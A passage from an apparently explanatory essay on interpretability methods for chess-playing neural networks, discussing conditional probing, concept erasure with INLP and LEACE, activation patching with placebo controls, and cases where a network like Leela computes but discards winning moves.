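Probe A almost always gives the head's answer, so it probably reads the estimate. Probe B corrects half of the head's errors but makes 500 new ones. If it only copied the head's answers and changed 5.6% of them at random, it would correct at most about 56 errors.

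This comparison slightly flatters the probe. The head is probably least certain where it is wrong, so a little noise would change its answer more often there. Conditional probing solves this by adding the head's three outputs, **p**, to the baseline features B:

$$I_V(h \to Y \mid B, \mathbf{p}) = H_V(Y \mid B, \mathbf{p}) - H_V(Y \mid B, \mathbf{p}, h).$$

A value near zero means the activations add nothing that this type of probe can use beyond the features and the estimate. A clearly positive value means the activations contain information about the result that the head's output lacks.

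That information still might not be the exact value. The head learned to evaluate whole games, while the probe trained only on endings, so the probe may be using the same threats and distances with weights that suit endings better. Testing the probe on an ending absent from its training would help, because weights tuned to one ending are less likely to correct the head's errors in another. It would also help to look through the positions that the probe gets right and the head gets wrong. If most of them involve forks, for example, adding an input for forks to the baseline and repeating the comparison would show how much of the gain is left.

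### Accuracy and depth to conversion

Many shortcuts that a researcher might overlook, such as forks and undefended pieces, decide the result within a few moves. If the probe's lead over the baselines comes from these shortcuts, the lead should be large when the depth to conversion is two or three moves and small when it is ten.

A plot of accuracy against depth can mislead, because only won and lost positions have a depth. If the plot showed only wins, a probe that always output "win" would score 100% at every depth. Each depth should therefore include as many losses as wins, with the same material signature and side to move. This limits the plot to endings where both players can win at that depth, such as king and pawn against king and pawn. Draws need a separate plot, perhaps using the decision depth that Haque and colleagues defined. Grouping neighbouring depths also helps, because each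 point then covers more positions. With 100 positions and an accuracy of 90%, the margin of error is about plus or minus 6 percentage points.

A lead that persists at twenty moves would not show that the network looks twenty moves ahead. A network that had learned about the opposition could do as well in Shapiro's 19-move win with king and pawn against king as in a five-move win. The direct evidence of look-ahead in Leela covers short lines. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that, in puzzles the network solved, probes could identify the third move of the best line, counting both players' moves, with about 90% accuracy.

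A fall in the probe's accuracy with depth is hard to interpret by itself. Haque and colleagues found that Leela chose more wrong moves at depths with fewer positions, so accuracy could fall because such positions were rare in training. Plotting the adjusted value head's accuracy on the same positions helps. If both curves fall together, the probe is probably reading the head's estimate. If the probe stays accurate where the head gets worse, it must be using something else.

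### Removing material from the activations

Researchers can also try to delete material from the activations and then train the probe again. The oldest of the methods discussed here, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe for the unwanted concept and removes the direction w that this probe uses:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w.$$

It then trains another probe on what remains, removes its direction, and continues until no linear probe does better than a constant guess.

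Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test whether a network needs the information that INLP deletes. They removed grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT, a language model, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Deleting coarse parts of speech reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting information about where phrases start had almost no effect, although a probe could detect those starts with 85.1% accuracy. Across six properties, probe accuracy didn't correlate with the effect of deletion.

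Deleting anything can harm a network, so amnesic probing needs a control that removes the same number of random directions. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment with INLP and two newer methods. Word-prediction accuracy was 94.12% before they removed grammatical relations, such as subject and object. The table shows the accuracy afterwards.

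| Method | Projections | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original experiment | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% |
| INLP, repeat | 779 | 8.74% | 4.67% |
| Mean projection | 41 | 79.49% | 93.98% |
| LEACE | 41 | 86.82% | 93.71% |

BERT's vectors have only 768 numbers, so INLP destroyed nearly everything in them. In the repeat, random removal did more damage than INLP, so the drop is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. The newer methods removed far less and passed the control.

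*LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a concept if and only if every class of that concept has the same average activation vector. The method makes these averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. To erase ten piece counts, it would remove at most ten directions. The guarantee holds only for linear probes and for the positions used to fit the eraser, so a probe with hidden layers might still recover the counts.

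### How erasure fails when material predicts the result

Erasure is least reliable when the unwanted concept correlates with the label, as material does in ordinary endgame positions. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe for a concept can put weight on features of the correlated label even if the concept's own features would give it perfect accuracy. This happens when the label's features help to separate the hardest examples. INLP then removes some information about the label along with the concept.

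To test this, Kumar and colleagues built classifiers that did not use the concept at all, so removing it should have changed nothing. But when they removed it with INLP, accuracy fell to chance on a synthetic task, and fell faster when the concept and label were more strongly correlated. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, accuracy also fell to chance at every correlation above zero that they tried. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifiers used the concept. In a chess experiment, INLP could remove a direction that records who is winning along with material. The probe's accuracy would then drop, and the researcher might conclude that the probe had only been counting pieces.

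LEACE doesn't train a probe, but it has a related problem. Suppose the labels are "win" and "not a win", and that an eraser has made material unreadable among positions with the same result. Their average activations are then m₁ for wins and m₀ for the rest, whoever has more material. If the player wins a share π₁ of the positions with a material lead and π₀ of those without one, the average activations with and without the lead differ by

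$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(m_1 - m_0).$$

LEACE makes this difference zero. If a lead makes a win more likely, π₁ is greater than π₀, so m₁ and m₀ must be equal, and no linear probe can then predict the result. If a linear probe can still predict the result, material must still be readable among positions with the same result. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved this conflict in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* and tested it on 85 pairs of facial attributes with four image networks. After LEACE, attributes remained detectable within label classes in every network.

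In a matched-material set, π₁ equals π₀ and the conflict disappears, so the researcher should fit the eraser on such a set. He et al. propose a version of LEACE for unmatched data that removes only the differences within each label class. For exact values, this version would compare positions with different material but the same result.

A more selective eraser doesn't necessarily help. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) describes SPLICE, which removes a concept while preserving the activations' covariance with a chosen label. The paper also proves that erasers that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions from a new linear classifier trained without regularization. SPLICE and LEACE delete the same directions, so a probe retrained this way would have the same accuracy with either. The choice between them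 matters when the rest of the network stays frozen, as in amnesic probing.

Even on a matched set, erasing material may also remove other useful information. A late layer could store the network's estimate as a single number that adds together material and king activity. That number correlates with material, so erasing material would remove all of it, including the part about the kings. A drop in accuracy could therefore mean that the probe relied on material, or that the erasure removed other information it used. Accuracy that remains after erasure is good evidence that a linear probe isn't just adding up pieces.

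Kumar and colleagues' sanity check is easy to adapt. The researcher trains a probe only on rook and pawn against rook with White to move, where the piece counts never change, then applies the material eraser, fitted on several endings, without retraining the probe. The probe's accuracy should stay about the same; if it falls, the eraser has removed more than the piece counts.

### Changing what the probe reads

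Erasure tests whether a network performs worse when information is removed from it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* contrasts this with activation patching, which tests whether the information a probe has identified is enough to produce the behaviour. Both methods work on a network that is already trained, unlike Pálsson and Björnsson's retraining.

A chess experiment could use two positions from the control sets. In both, White is to move with a pawn on d6 and the black king is on c8. The position is a draw if the white king stands on c6 (call it s₁) and a win if it stands on d5 (s₂). Let w be the difference between the probe's weights for "win" and "draw". The researcher changes the activations of s₁ to

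$$h'(s_1) = h(s_1) + \frac{w \cdot h(s_2) - w \cdot h(s_1)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w,$$

and lets the remaining layers run. For the drawn position, the probe now gives the same difference between its win and draw scores as for the won one, while everything at right angles to w stays the same. If the probe reads an average over squares, adding the same vector to every square has the required effect.

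The controls are changes of the same size in other directions. Random directions are the usual choice, but most of them don't correspond to anything the network represents. A placebo direction for a related concept is a stricter control. Good candidates here are material and the distance between the kings, which is two moves in s₁ and three in s₂.

| Effect of the change | Interpretation |
|---|---|
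| Neither value nor move changes | the later layers don't use this direction, or recover the information from elsewhere |
| Value changes, but a placebo changes it as much | the effect isn't specific to what the probe reads |
| Value changes more than with any placebo | the later layers probably use this information, which may be the estimate |
| Value and move both change more than with any placebo | the information probably affects play as well as evaluation |

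None of these outcomes distinguishes the estimate from the exact value. To do that, the researcher could return to the positions where the head is wrong and double the difference between the probe's win and draw scores, whatever its sign. The doubling requires no tablebase label. If it corrects the head much more often than it makes a correct answer wrong, the network probably contained better information about the result than it used.

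Knowing that a position is won doesn't tell a player which move wins, so the network's choice of move needs a separate interpretation. If a change raised the value of every move equally, the network would still choose the same move. An unchanged move is therefore only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the exact value.

### Pins and other misleading interventions

*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) ran this kind of test for absolute pins, in which a piece can't legally move because it would expose its own king. The study used the 270-million-parameter network of Ruoss and colleagues, which plays without search. Its linear probe clearly beat the baselines.

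The researchers then shifted the network's activations along the average difference in activations between positions with and without a pin. This changed the network's value prediction, which is one of a series of ranges. By the usual standards, the probe had detected something the network uses.

Two further controls weakened that conclusion. The placebo was a direction for the broader concept of a king in line with a bishop, rook or queen, whether or not anything is pinned. At the same size, this direction changed the value output more than the pin direction did, although the two were nearly at right angles. The value prediction often moved into another range, but the recommended move rarely changed. In both this network and a 9-million-parameter version, the layers where the probe worked best were not those where the intervention had the most effect.

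The network could represent pins in a form that this direction misses, so the study doesn't show that it ignores them. It does show that strong baselines and a visible effect on the output are not enough. In a study of exact values, a material direction could similarly have a larger effect than the probe's direction, even when the probe did well on matched material.

Interventions can also mislead researchers about what a part of a network does. Earlier causal tests suggested that an attention head in Maia-3, a chess transformer, detected knight forks. *Fork Around and Find Out Part 3* re-examined the head using specially constructed positions and showed that it mostly suppresses pointless knight moves. The head does affect forks, but describing it as a fork detector was too narrow.

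Probe directions do sometimes control behaviour as expected. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar used linear probes to edit a chess-playing transformer's internal representation of the board. The edits succeeded 88% of the time, judged by whether the model's moves were legal. Piece positions are much simpler information than who is winning, and a model that reads only moves has to track them to play legally, so a similar success rate for exact values would be more surprising.

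### Solutions that the network finds and then discards

A network can also compute a better move internally than the one it plays. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025, since revised), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek fed activations from Leela's intermediate layers through its policy head to see which move each layer ranked highest. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. They call these "forgotten puzzles" and collected 8,648 of them, using the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues.

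Look-ahead still seemed to work in these puzzles. Probes identified the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The researchers also found one attention connection that passes information from the third move's target square back to the first move's target square. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, cutting this connection alone had a larger effect than cutting all 4,095 others in the same attention head.

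They suspected that a learned preference for safe play was overriding the solution, since 87.3% of the winning lines involved a sacrifice. To test this, they shifted the activations at layer 13 so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same change but failed 129 that it had solved before. Shifting the activations in random directions had much less effect.

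The override was also a mistake by the standard of the network's own training. When the researchers ran the search that generates Leela's training targets, it put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the winning move.

In such positions, a probe for exact values could be right while the network plays a losing move. Someone who judged the network only by its moves would wrongly dismiss the probe's success as a coincidence. But the study doesn't show that Leela represents exact values. The value head rated the position after the winning move higher than the one after Leela's choice in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, but it evaluated each in a separate run, so the activations from the original position need not have contained that comparison. The causal tests also used a single network with about 109 million parameters, which is smaller than BT4, with 191 million.

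### The case for unused values and learned heuristics

A value that the network represents but doesn't use may seem unimportant. Elazar and colleagues' finding about phrase boundaries supports this view. BERT's last layer encoded the boundaries, but its word predictions didn't depend on them, so researchers learned little about the network's behaviour from the probe.

*Playing Dumb* gives a reason to care about information even when a network doesn't use it. Maia-2 often blunders when set to imitate weak players, although probes can still read chess concepts from its activations. The researchers retrained only its final layer, using positions where the network already found the best move at its highest skill setting. In the lowest skill band, accuracy on new positions of this kind rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The activations must therefore have contained enough information to choose much better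 moves, though retraining the final layer doesn't show how Maia-2 originally chose its moves.

The same could be true of exact values. A researcher could freeze Leela's other layers and retrain its value head on tablebase labels, which would amount to training a probe with one hidden layer. If the new head were much more accurate than the original, it could help an engine evaluate endings too large for the tables, even if the original head had never used the information. Its accuracy on those endings would be uncertain, since nobody could check most of its answers.

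Another objection is that exact values may be the wrong thing to look for. Leela learns to predict game results and to imitate its search, and what it has learned may be best described as a set of good heuristics. The preference for safe play that makes it lose the solutions to forgotten puzzles appears to be one of these. When Sandmann and colleagues combined the network with search, using the final layer instead of the one before it made forgotten puzzles need more search, but it helped with puzzles the network already solved. The preference may therefore be useful in most games, even though it fails on unusual sacrifices.

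On this view, the experiment hasn't failed if the probe's lead over the controls disappears once the researcher adds inputs for forks and pawn races. Those inputs may describe well how the network evaluates endings, and that description can be tested. For example, a network that evaluates each threat separately should misjudge king and pawn positions in which Black can meet either of two threats but not both. If the network evaluates those positions correctly too, the list of heuristics is incomplete.
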